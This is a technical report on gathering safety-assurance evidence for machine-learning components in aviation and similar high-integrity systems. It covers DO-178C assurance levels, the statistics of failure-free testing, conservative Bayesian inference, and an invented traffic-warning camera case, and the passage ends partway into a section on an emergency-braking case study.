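# Gathering assurance evidence for machine learning in high-integrity systems without a long service record

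## What development assurance asks for, and what operating history normally adds

Before an airliner, a car or an infusion pump goes into service, somebody has to decide that it is safe enough. For aircraft, a public authority decides, and the maker has to provide evidence. Much of it comes from development assurance, the planned activities that justify confidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation, to a degree that fits the risk. Operating history supports this evidence with a record of a known version's use in real service, under known conditions, with failures reported. Engineers mostly build new designs using parts and methods that have already been in service for decades.

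Machine-learning components fit this arrangement badly. Such a component consists of one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run, and engineers assure it as a single unit. Training on examples, rather than a programmer, determines its behaviour. The difficulty is easiest to see in civil aviation, which spells out its safety rules more fully than most fields. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, reviewed 70 papers and found proposals that ranged from predicting when a part will fail to detecting runways and landing without a pilot. They reported that no commercial aircraft carried an AI component at that time.

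### Failure conditions and their targets

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, bases its safety rules for large aeroplanes on the idea of a failure condition. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines this as an effect on the aeroplane, its occupants or other people to which one or more failures or errors contribute, taking into account the phase of flight, adverse conditions and outside events. Engineers look for failure conditions in a functional hazard assessment, where they work out what happens if each of the aircraft's functions stops, works wrongly, or acts when it should not. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), the computer scientist John Rushby rates malfunction and unintended function as often more serious than loss of function.

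Each failure condition then goes into one of five severity classes. The class determines how often the condition may occur and, for software and complex electronics, the development assurance level (DAL), which is the rigour developers must apply.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Usual DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | E |
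| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slight extra crew workload | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, crew overloaded, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

The probability is an average over the whole fleet. Engineers divide the number of times they predict the condition will occur in the life of all aeroplanes of the type by the total hours those aeroplanes are expected to fly. The figure for minor conditions is for reference, and applicants need not show that they meet it.

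The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition dates from the 1960s, when the British authority was setting standards for Concorde. The authority reckoned on about one severe accident per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of those to aircraft systems, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. It then assumed that an aeroplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. Rushby gives a second derivation. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10⁷ hours, so if none of a hundred possible catastrophes is to occur in that time, each must again stay near 10⁻⁹ per hour. He notes that recent types fly in the thousands and for longer, so these assumptions no longer describe real fleets. The FAA keeps the values because aircraft designed to them, under the accompanying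 qualitative rules, have proved acceptably safe in service, so the target itself rests on operating history.

Meeting the numerical target is also not sufficient by itself. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and the FAA does not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the condition can happen.

Luettig and colleagues classified the failures of a real learned system, ADIMA, by severity. ADIMA recognises which device is connected to a port of an aircraft computer from the way the device's voltage changes with current. The trial devices were coloured LED lamps. Mistaking one lamp colour for another has no safety effect. Taking a healthy lamp for a broken one leads to early maintenance, which is a minor condition, while taking a broken lamp for a healthy one is major. If ADIMA drives some other device as though it were a lamp, it may start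 a fire, which is catastrophic. Complete failure to detect anything has no safety effect in cabin lighting but is hazardous in emergency lighting. An overall accuracy figure for the network would be of little use here because it would count all these mistakes equally.

### Why software has a level and not a rate

A relay fails because it wears out or breaks, and its maker can estimate how often from the records of many identical relays. Software fails because of mistakes in its requirements, design or code rather than wear. Every copy contains the same mistake and fails when given the inputs that trigger it. Engineers call such failures systematic, and Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* acknowledges that there is no agreed way to calculate their rate.

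Engineers can test every state of a simple device and inspect its whole design. For integrated or complex systems, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. Directly measuring a failure rate near 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would take something like a billion flight hours before the system could carry passengers. The FAA therefore sets how rigorously developers must look for mistakes according to how severe the effects of a mistake could be.

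The main standard for software is DO-178. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* recognises the current edition, DO-178C, which sets out objectives, activities that would satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met. Rushby counted 66 objectives for Level A, 65 for Level B, 57 for Level C and 28 for Level D in the previous edition, DO-178B. People independent of the development team must carry out some of the objectives. Severity and level are less tightly linked outside large aeroplanes. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, says that Level D may suffice on a small uncrewed aircraft even for a system that could cause loss of control.

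The counts expose an oddity that Rushby calls a conundrum. Going from Level B to Level A cuts the tolerable failure rate a hundredfold and adds one objective. All the objectives concern correctness, and it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures per hour. Rushby favours an answer that he takes from Littlewood and others. Suppose that software is either perfect, meaning that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs, or imperfect. Perfect software contributes nothing to the failure probability, so for a system that acts on demand (each demand being one occasion on which it has to do its job):

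P(failure on a demand) = P(imperfect) × P(failure on a demand, if imperfect)

If the chance of imperfection is 1 in 100 and imperfect software would fail on 1 demand in 1,000, the chance of failure on a given demand is the product, 1 in 100,000. More rigour helps by lowering the chance of imperfection. This seems the best account available of what the levels do, but the probability of imperfection is a judgement that an assessor can hardly make from one program alone. The assessor has to rely on how earlier programs built in the same way turned out.

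### From aircraft requirement to code to test

Under these standards, developers start with the aircraft's functions, such as keeping the engines supplied with fuel and the aeroplane in balance. Engineers allocate each function to a system, here fuel management, and write requirements for that system. They break those down into requirements for individual items of hardware and software, which state exactly how the system should pump fuel among the tanks. Programmers write code to meet the item requirements, and testers check the code against them. At every step, somebody has to show that the lower level covers the higher one and that each piece of the lower level is there for a reason.

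One Level A objective is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which measures how thoroughly tests exercise the decisions in a program, including each condition that can change a decision's outcome. Testers must derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code. Rushby finds three purposes in this. It forces thorough testing, and it forces detailed requirements, because vague ones could not generate tests that reach every branch. It also exposes code that no requirement explains, which may be unreachable or do something nobody intended.

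A trained network breaks the chain between high-level and lower-level requirements. One of ADIMA's high-level requirements is that it shall accurately identify each known LED colour. For a conventional program, an engineer would then specify that, at a given current, a voltage between certain limits means red. ADIMA has laboratory measurements and a trained network instead. The FAA explains in its roadmap that, in general, the designer can neither derive lower-level requirements that directly describe the trained model nor validate them by showing that they cover the level above. The model is in effect the lowest level of requirements, and it may consist of thousands of weights used in basic arithmetic, none of which an engineer can trace to a higher-level requirement.

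The chain of traceability still holds below the model. Programmers turn the finished network into software or a specialised chip, and conventional methods can show that they did so faithfully, but these methods can trace the code only as far up as the model's definition. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a briefing by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE on the guidance they are drafting for machine learning in aviation, draws the same contrast between ordinary software, which people design for other people to read, and a model's low-level design, which a machine produces and which has no direct link to functional needs.

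MC/DC is much less useful here too, because code that runs a network is largely multiplication and addition, with few decisions to cover. A modest set of tests could reach every branch and reveal almost nothing about what the network does with an unusual input. Failure mode analysis is also less effective. The FAA warns that engineers may be unable to identify a model's anomalous behaviour at all, and it suggests extensive stress testing of the component, with further tests at system and aircraft level.

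Tracing had limits even before machine learning, because code can trace perfectly to a requirement that is wrong. According to Rushby, most errors in aircraft software are errors in the requirements. Tracing was most effective against behaviour that no requirement called for. This is also where AI poses the greatest difficulty, according to the FAA's roadmap, which uses the term innocuity for showing that whatever a system contains beyond its intended behaviour does no unacceptable harm.

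### Three histories that may be missing

If a component cannot follow the chain, an engineer might hope to rely on experience, which the FAA does give weight. For major failure conditions, a satisfactory service record of similar equipment, together with an appraisal of the design and its installation, is usually enough. For hazardous and catastrophic failure conditions, the FAA requires close similarity in both design and operating conditions. The circular's definition of a conventional system is a useful guide to what experience has to cover. A system is conventional if its functionality, the technology that implements it and its intended usage all match, or closely resemble, those of approved systems in common use. A machine-learning component can fall short on each of these independently, so it helps to consider the histories of the product, the development method and the operating environment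 separately.

Product history is the service record of the specific version of the component being assured. Aviation has almost none for machine learning. Luettig and colleagues' claim that no AI flies on commercial aircraft depends partly on what one counts as AI, since the FAA's roadmap describes the risk models of ACAS X, the newer collision-avoidance standard, as developed through machine learning. Road vehicles have far more hours. Luettig and colleagues describe the car industry's safety approach as relying on millions of hours of driving, with a human driver expected to step in, and they cite 400 US crashes involving partially automated driver assistance between June 2021 and May 2022. Those hours record the system and its driver together, so they don't establish how the model would have performed alone.

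A product record also covers only one version, so it matters whether the model can change. The FAA distinguishes learned systems, whose models the developers fix before service, from learning systems, which keep changing in service. Developers of a learned system may collect data in service, retrain the model and issue an update, but each new version has to go through safety assurance again. Nobody can qualify every version of a learning system, so the assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. In 2024 the FAA thought harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems were possible in three to five years. It gave learning systems lower priority and expected them to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years. From here on, "machine-learning component" means a learned system unless the text names learning systems.

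Method history is the record of other systems that engineers have built the same way. Conventional software has a long one. The first DO-178 appeared in 1982, with revisions in 1985, 1992 and 2012, and Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. The fault lay mainly in what the designers had required of the software. The crashes weaken the record, but they involved the kind of fault that Rushby's remark about requirements would lead us to expect.

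The reasons development assurance works are less certain than the fact that it does. Rushby credits sound objectives, but also careful accident investigation, slow change between aircraft generations, experienced suppliers and close oversight. The purpose of most objectives is not written down, and he warns that a substitute might serve one purpose of an objective and miss others. This is the main obstacle for machine learning, because engineers have to replace the objectives that a network cannot meet without knowing for certain which objectives made development assurance effective.

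The replacement guidance has no record of use yet. SAE International and EUROCAE set up their joint committee in 2019, and it first examined whether existing standards fit machine learning at all, in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval*, compared seven existing standards and guidelines with the committee's own list of objectives, and only three covered more than half of it. The list was a draft, so the result reflects disagreement about what such a method should include as much as gaps in the seven documents. The first ballot on the new guidance drew about 1,800 comments. By August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming to publish it in June 2026, only for models that do not adapt in service and only up to Level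 C. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists the guidance, ED-324, as under development. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a final report on research from 2021 to 2024, also describes uncertainty about how to certify such components with confidence. Many hours of operation on one product do not resolve this uncertainty. They may show that one model has behaved well, but they give an assessor little reason to expect the same of the next model from the same process.

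Environment history is experience of the conditions in which the component will work. Engineers specify the intended conditions as an operational design domain, including the runways, the light and weather, and the sensors and their state. The FAA uses the same idea under another name when it requires the developer of a learned system to consider the whole range of conditions that the product will meet in its lifetime.

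For ordinary equipment, experience in one environment often applies to another because engineers can rank environments by severity. The FAA asks that conditions on the aircraft be no harsher than those for which the equipment has qualified, and equipment that survives strong vibration will normally survive weak vibration. Images can't be ranked this way, so detecting runways on ten thousand rainy approaches does not show that a network will detect them in low sun on wet tarmac. ADIMA's reference curves come from a laboratory, and an aged lamp or a miswired port may produce a curve unlike any of them, so its designers added a second network to flag such inputs.

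Environment history can be missing even when everything else is in place. If a model has a long, clean record at large airports in temperate countries, little of that record applies to a mountain airstrip, even though the software and the way it was developed are unchanged. To judge how much applies, someone must first describe the old and new conditions in terms relevant to the model's behaviour. The FAA still lists whether a designer can describe the operating environment adequately as a research question.

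## How much failure-free operation a safety target demands

If a component has no operating history, an engineer can try to create one by running it in realistic conditions and recording every failure. The best possible outcome is no failures. How long such a run must last depends on the safety target and can be found with a short probability calculation.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that the component fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. Its chance of getting through T hours without failing is e^(−λT). The higher λ is, the less likely a long clean run becomes, so a clean run is evidence against high values of λ. Engineers pick a small probability a, often 0.05, and reject every rate at which a clean run of that length would have had a smaller chance than a. The highest rate they can't reject solves e^(−λT) = a, so that at confidence 1 − a

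λ ≤ −ln(a) / T

Since −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, T clean hours support a rate of at most 3/T at 95% confidence. For a component that acts on demand, with probability p of failing each time, the chance of n clean demands is (1 − p)^n. The number needed to support p is therefore

n = ln(a) / ln(1 − p)

which is again about 3/p at 95% when p is small.

With one failure, the engineer needs 58% more hours than with none. The chance of at most one failure in T hours is e^(−λT)(1 + λT), which drops to 0.05 when λT reaches 4.74. The figures at 95% confidence are as follows:

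| Target rate per hour | Hours needed, no failure | Hours needed, one failure | Time for 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year, no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,700 | Under a day |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 470,000 | About five weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 47 million | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 1,000 years |

Operation alone can thus support a target for a major failure condition, at least for a component that already flies on a large fleet. It can't support the target for a catastrophic condition within the life of any aircraft type. Targets per demand can be easier to meet. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyses a camera system that warns taxiing pilots of No Entry signs. Loss of the warning is a minor condition, and the safety analysis allows the learned component a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight.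 By the formula above, supporting that target takes about 15,000 failure-free flights, which twenty aircraft making five flights a day would complete in five months.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the corresponding calculation for road vehicles in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American traffic at the time killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that automated vehicles do no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. That is 11 million vehicle-hours, far below aviation's 3 billion hours, because the record of human drivers is a much easier standard to match. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, would require observing about a hundred deaths, and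 so driving close to 9 billion miles.

The figures for one failure assume that nobody changes the component afterwards. In practice engineers fix the cause and are tempted to restart the count from zero. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that restarting is the less cautious choice. In their example, the software must have a 99% probability of handling the next 46 demands. An assessor who starts by treating all failure probabilities as equally likely needs 4,602 clean demands. If one demand fails and the assessor assumes that the fix changed nothing, the total rises to 9,229. The failure must have come within the first 4,602 demands, so at least 4,627 remain, which is slightly more than a fresh start would require. If the failure came early, far more remain.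 The total doubles because the requirement concerns predicted performance. For a bound at fixed confidence, it would rise by about half.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how nuclear regulators dealt with such numbers when licensing Britain's Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. The original target for the reactor's software-based protection system was at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software and could support a stronger reliability claim. After licensing, engineers ran extensive tests that supported 1 in 1,000 with high confidence. Reaching 99% confidence in that figure takes 4,602 demands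 without a failure.

### Attempts to shorten the test

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) asked in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* whether any statistical technique could avoid such long tests. They took a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours. Waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

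One proposal was to use reliability growth models, which fit a curve to the failure rates recorded as engineers remove successive faults and then extrapolate it. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an earlier experiment, in which removing faults had cut one program's failure probability from 0.98 per input to under 0.001. On the fitted curve, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Across six programs, this figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

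Testing software and fixing the faults it reveals brings diminishing returns. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) illustrates this with a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures the ratio had risen to 70. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

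Bishop and Bloomfield derived a cautious version of the growth argument. If a program starts with N faults, its expected failure rate after usage time t is at most N/(et), where e is about 2.718. An estimate of N is enough to make a prediction, but the bound is hard to apply to a trained network. The network's errors come from thousands of weights acting together, so there is no obvious set of faults to count. Retraining to correct one error may also introduce others.

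Another proposal was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine the outputs by voting. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, run once a second and fail independently, the voted system fails about 10⁻⁸ times per hour. Without independence, Butler and Finelli put the failure probability anywhere up to about 10⁻². Testing can't settle whether the versions fail independently. Versions that each fail at 10⁻⁵ per hour might fail together at 10⁻⁷, and a century of testing would probably not reveal it. Experiments at lower reliability have been discouraging. In one, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more coincident errors than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini report Littlewood and Miller's explanation that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one version suggests that the input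 is hard for the other versions too. This should hold strongly for networks trained on similar images, since low sun will make most of them more likely to fail.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that acts ten times a second needs 1.1 million years of testing to reach their target. One that acts once an hour needs 32 years, and one that acts once a month needs 16 days. They call these figures optimistic, since slower systems usually take longer to process an input and somebody has to check each answer. Still, the exception matters for functions such as collision avoidance, which has to act only when the aircraft encounters another.

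### What a clean run gives an assessor reason to believe

A confidence level describes how often a test of this kind would give a misleading result, not the probability that this particular component will fail next year, which is closer to what an authority wants to know. To calculate that probability, an assessor must start with a prior belief about the failure rate and update it on the evidence using Bayes' theorem.

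Littlewood and Strigini first did this for an assessor who knows nothing, whom they represent by treating every rate as equally plausible. After t₀ clean hours, the assessor's belief about λ has the density t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving a further t hours over that belief gives

P(t more clean hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is exactly one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has only an even chance of running another thousand without failure, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running a million more.

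Littlewood and Strigini concede that total ignorance is unrealistic, since engineers generally know something about what they have built. They therefore ask what an assessor would have to believe before testing to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the median time to failure is a million hours. One prior that meets this requirement gives the software a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before any testing, so the test adds almost nothing. Other priors that meet it are even closer to the conclusion.

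The belief must then come from another source, possibly the development method's record. If a method has succeeded in all n earlier uses, an assessor who started with no knowledge of the method should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten still leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next product falls short, even if it is comparable with the earlier ones. For machine-learning guidance that nobody has yet used, n is zero and the formula gives a probability of one half.

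Engineers disagree about what follows from this. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini report that some respected practitioners reject probabilities for design faults altogether, while others defend DO-178's reliance on process on the grounds that 10⁻⁹ is impossible to demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini accept neither view, because choosing between two sets of practices requires some idea of how often dangerous systems are approved under each. This objection is hard to answer even for a method with a long record, and harder for one without. They also deny having proposed a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴, on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that engineers can feasibly collect.

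Industrial standards are somewhat more favourable to statistical tests. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its most demanding level, but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

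If the prior matters so much, an assessor needs a way to state one without inventing detail. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others, most of them at City University London, developed conservative Bayesian inference for this purpose. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies. Many complete priors fit those beliefs, and the method finds the one that gives the most pessimistic answer given the test results.

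Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 2,000 demands (0.0005), but specifies nothing else about its failure probability. Before testing, the most pessimistic prior consistent with that belief puts 99% of the probability at 0.0005 and 1% on a system that always fails. The expected failure probability is then about 0.0105, more than twenty times the expert's figure. Bishop and colleagues find that it drops to 0.00057 after 50 demands without a failure, since a system that always fails could not have produced that result. However many more demands succeed, it never drops below 0.0005, because the most pessimistic prior still puts the 99% at that value.

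The floor disappears if the expert gives some probability to the system having no faults at all. This is the possibility of perfection that Rushby used to explain what assurance levels achieve. Let q be the prior probability of no faults, and suppose the expert says nothing about how the remaining 1 − q is distributed. The worst prior puts all of it on a single failure probability z. After n clean demands, Bayes' theorem gives an expected failure probability of

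(1 − q) z (1 − z)^n / [q + (1 − q)(1 − z)^n]

Dropping the second term in the denominator can only make the result larger. What remains is (1 − q)/q multiplied by z(1 − z)^n. This last factor is small when z is small, because such a system rarely fails, and also when z is large, because such a system would hardly have survived the test. It is greatest at z = 1/(n + 1), where it is just below 1/(en). Hence

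expected failure probability ≤ (1 − q) / (q e n)

With q = 0.9 and n = 1,000, the bound is about 4 × 10⁻⁵. An assessor who treated all failure probabilities as equally likely would reach only about 10⁻³ from the same test.

| Prior probability of no faults | Bound after 1,000 clean demands | Clean demands for 10⁻⁵ | Clean demands for 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 37,000 | 370 million |
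| 0.9 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4,100 | 41 million |
| 0.99 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 370 | 3.7 million |

Confidence that a system is faultless also helps with predictions over a long life. As the number of future demands grows, the predicted chance of surviving them all falls towards the probability that the system is faultless, but not below it. In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues give lifetime freedom from failure as one reason for claiming a probability of perfection, and they look for supporting evidence in the operating experience of earlier, similar systems. The alternative is to claim less at first, as *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests. It compares perhaps 1,000 test flights before certification with the more than 62 million that the Airbus A320 family had flown, and proposes an initial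 claim covering only the first six months of service.

The method has two drawbacks. First, an assessor who knows less needs more evidence. When Salako and Muhammad revisited the requirement for 46 future demands, keeping only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three ranges of failure probability, the number of failure-free demands needed rose from 4,602 to 46,861. Second, the method is easy to misapply because the worst prior depends on the measure being calculated. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that using the worst prior for one measure, such as the expected failure rate, to calculate another always gives an over-optimistic result.

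### Whether a trained model can have no faults

The attractive figures above depend on q. Bishop and colleagues imagine an expert who believes in perfection because the system does something very simple, has a very simple design, and has passed some formal verification. A trained image classifier usually meets none of these conditions.

A learned system's errors are systematic, like those of ordinary software. Pai defines the model's failure probability as the total probability, in service, of the inputs it gets wrong. "No faults" then means a correct response to every input in the operational design domain. Pai calls this perfect generalisation and explains that limited data and uncertainty about the true relation between inputs and outputs can often prevent it. Test results already show that most classifiers have faults. If a network misclassifies 1 test image in 200, for example, q is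 zero.

A better case is possible for the whole component. Pai's warning system collects detections from twelve successive images and confirms a sign once enough of them agree, so missing the sign in one image does no harm. If "no faults" means never missing a sign altogether, a few errors on test images don't rule it out. But whatever spoils one image, such as glare or a dirty sign, will probably spoil all twelve. The assessor needs reason to believe that nothing in the operational design domain does this, and has no population of similar components in long service to check that belief against. A prior of 0.9 therefore looks unjustified for a vision component at present. A small network with few inputs may be an exception if mathematical analysis can cover its whole input range.

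If the assessor has stated only a probability that the system has no faults, a single failure reduces the guaranteed chance of future success to zero. Salako and Muhammad explain that the failure shows the system has faults, and the assessor has stated no other belief that rules out a system that nearly always fails.

A weaker assumption is that the failure probability is probably very low without being zero, which *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, a thesis from the City University group, terms quasi-perfection. Let q now be the probability that the failure probability is at most some small value ε. The same reasoning gives

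expected failure probability ≤ ε + (1 − q) / [q e n (1 − ε)^n]

With ε = 10⁻⁶, q = 0.9 and n = 1,000, the result is 4.2 × 10⁻⁵, almost the same as before. With ε = 10⁻⁴ it is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, and more testing cannot bring it below 10⁻⁴. This version is more credible for a trained model because it allows for rare errors. But the assessor still needs evidence for ε, and evidence for 10⁻⁶ is hardly easier to find than evidence of perfection. A failure would also still undermine the claim, because the worst-case prior places the favourable probability on a failure probability of zero unless the assessor can justify a lower limit above zero.

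### Assumptions that fail in service

All these formulas assume constant conditions. If a component flies 300,000 hours without failure, 1% of them in low sun, the overall bound is 10⁻⁵ per hour, but the bound for low sun alone, based on 3,000 hours, is 10⁻³. A new operator whose airports face the evening sun can't rely on the first figure. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference to reuse some of the earlier evidence after such a change for automated vehicles. In its example, the new area has fewer adverse scenarios than the old (9% against 14%), which motivates 90% confidence that it is no worse. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new area, confidence in the safety claim is 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raises it only to about 0.899, and further ones add almost nothing because the result is limited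 by the confidence that the new area is no worse.

The version must also stay the same, so strictly a retrained model starts again from zero hours. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent work that uses evidence from before a change, but the results depend on assuming that the change was an improvement or on prior confidence that the software has no faults. Retraining can improve a model on average but make it worse on a particular kind of input, so the developer would have to show improvement wherever it matters for safety.

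Demands must also be independent. A camera taking ten images a second collects 36,000 in an hour, but neighbouring images are nearly identical, and the hour may contain only a few distinct situations. Counting each image as a demand would greatly overstate the evidence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extend the conservative method to tests that may be correlated. Salako and Muhammad report from work of this kind that even small departures from independence can change the conclusion significantly.

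Finally, somebody must notice every failure. If people notice only a fraction d of failures, a clean record bounds dλ instead of λ, and the hours needed grow by a factor of 1/d. If half the failures go unnoticed, 300,000 hours become 600,000. A stuck relay is usually obvious, but a vision system that overlooks a distant aircraft may leave no trace unless the two aircraft come close or another sensor records the miss. Simulation partly solves this problem because the position of every simulated object is known, and Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They added that the main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the method for deciding which answers are correct can be trusted.

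## Choosing the function and setting a target that can be shown

The number of failure-free hours an engineer needs follows from the safety target, and the developer can influence the target by choosing what the component is for. A component that advises a pilot usually has less severe failures than one that steers. If it responds to rare events, the developer can also state its target per event, which is often easier to check. The work normally goes in this order:

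1. State the intended function precisely enough to test.
2. Work out what happens when the function fails, and how severe that is.
3. Choose an architecture, including what the pilot and other equipment will do.
4. Derive a measurable target for the machine-learning component.
5. Write down the operational design domain in which the component must meet it.

Developers often have to go back a step. If nobody could demonstrate the target from step 4, for example, they have to change the architecture or the function.

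### The function, its failures and the architecture

The same network can need very different assurance depending on what the aircraft does with its output. *Case Study*, from the Institute of Flight System Dynamics at the Technical University of Munich, considers three possible functions for a network that reads runway and taxiway signs. It assigns Level D if the network only announces signs to a pilot who stays fully in charge, and Level C if the network also makes an emergency stop, which the pilot can override, at a do-not-enter sign. If the network supports uncrewed aircraft that move around the airport on their own, it needs Level A or B, which is above the maximum in the draft aviation guidance.

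A human's ability to override a system does not always lower the assurance level it requires. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), Paul, Prince and colleagues analyse a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway centreline after touchdown. They assume Level A whether or not a human can override the autopilot, presumably because a pilot would have little time to react at that speed.

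Paul and colleagues' hazard assessment works down from the aircraft to the network. Losing the steering and steering wrongly are both catastrophic, and either can result from missing or misleading data on the aircraft's position and heading. They identify two causes within the network. The network may give wrong values for a slightly distorted image, such as a tilted one, if the training data contained nothing similar. Or the image may be so unusual that a filter rejects it, in which case the network produces no output instead of a possibly wrong one.

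The design has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, so that it can tolerate missing answers. Each camera has its own filter and network, and a flight management system combines the results. This protects against a broken camera or a dirty lens, but much less against darkness, which affects all three cameras at once.

### A traffic-warning camera

From here on, this report uses an invented example. A developer wants to fit a light aircraft with a forward-facing camera and a trained network that warns the pilot about converging traffic. The pilot continues to look out for traffic as before, and the system does not operate the controls.

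"Warns about converging traffic" is too vague to test. The developer could instead require the system to warn the pilot at least 15 seconds before the closest approach whenever another aircraft would pass within 150 metres if neither turned, and count any later warning as a miss. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 100 knots each close about 1.5 kilometres in 15 seconds, so the camera has to detect traffic at least that far away.

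If the system fails to warn the pilot, no harm results as long as the pilot sees the other aircraft anyway. The developer therefore defines the failure condition as the system failing to warn and the pilot then failing to see the aircraft, and classes it as major, which limits it to about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. False warnings are a separate failure condition with their own limit. If relevant encounters and false warnings each happen once per 100 hours, half of all warnings are false, and a pilot may begin to ignore them.

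The rate of the failure condition is

encounters per hour × P(component misses) × P(pilot misses, given that the component missed)

If a relevant encounter occurs once per 100 hours and the pilot misses 1 in 10 unaided, the rate of encounters missed by both pilot and component is 0.01 × m × 0.1 per hour, where m is the component's probability of missing an encounter. Setting this equal to 10⁻⁵ gives m = 0.01, so the component may miss 1 encounter in 100. This target is far more practical than 10⁻⁵ per hour because hundreds of representative encounters could support it, instead of hundreds of thousands of flight hours.

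The last factor is the weak point, because it should be the pilot's miss rate for encounters that the camera missed, and 1 in 10 is the pilot's average over all encounters. Suppose that one encounter in ten happens in haze, and that the pilot misses 55% of encounters in haze and 5% in clear air. The average is still 1 in 10. If nine-tenths of the camera's misses also happen in haze, the pilot misses half of them (0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5), and the component's allowance falls to 1 in 500. If the pilot missed everything that the camera missed, the allowance would be 1 in 1,000.

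Pilots may also look out less once they have a warning system, and data on unaided pilots would not show this. Until somebody measures how often the camera and the pilot miss the same aircraft, 1 in 500 is a safer overall target than 1 in 100.

### The emergency-braking case study

*Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar derivation for the original version of the system that warns taxiing pilots of No Entry signs. Pai reworked the part that alerts the pilot, left out automatic braking, and then derived requirements for the network itself.

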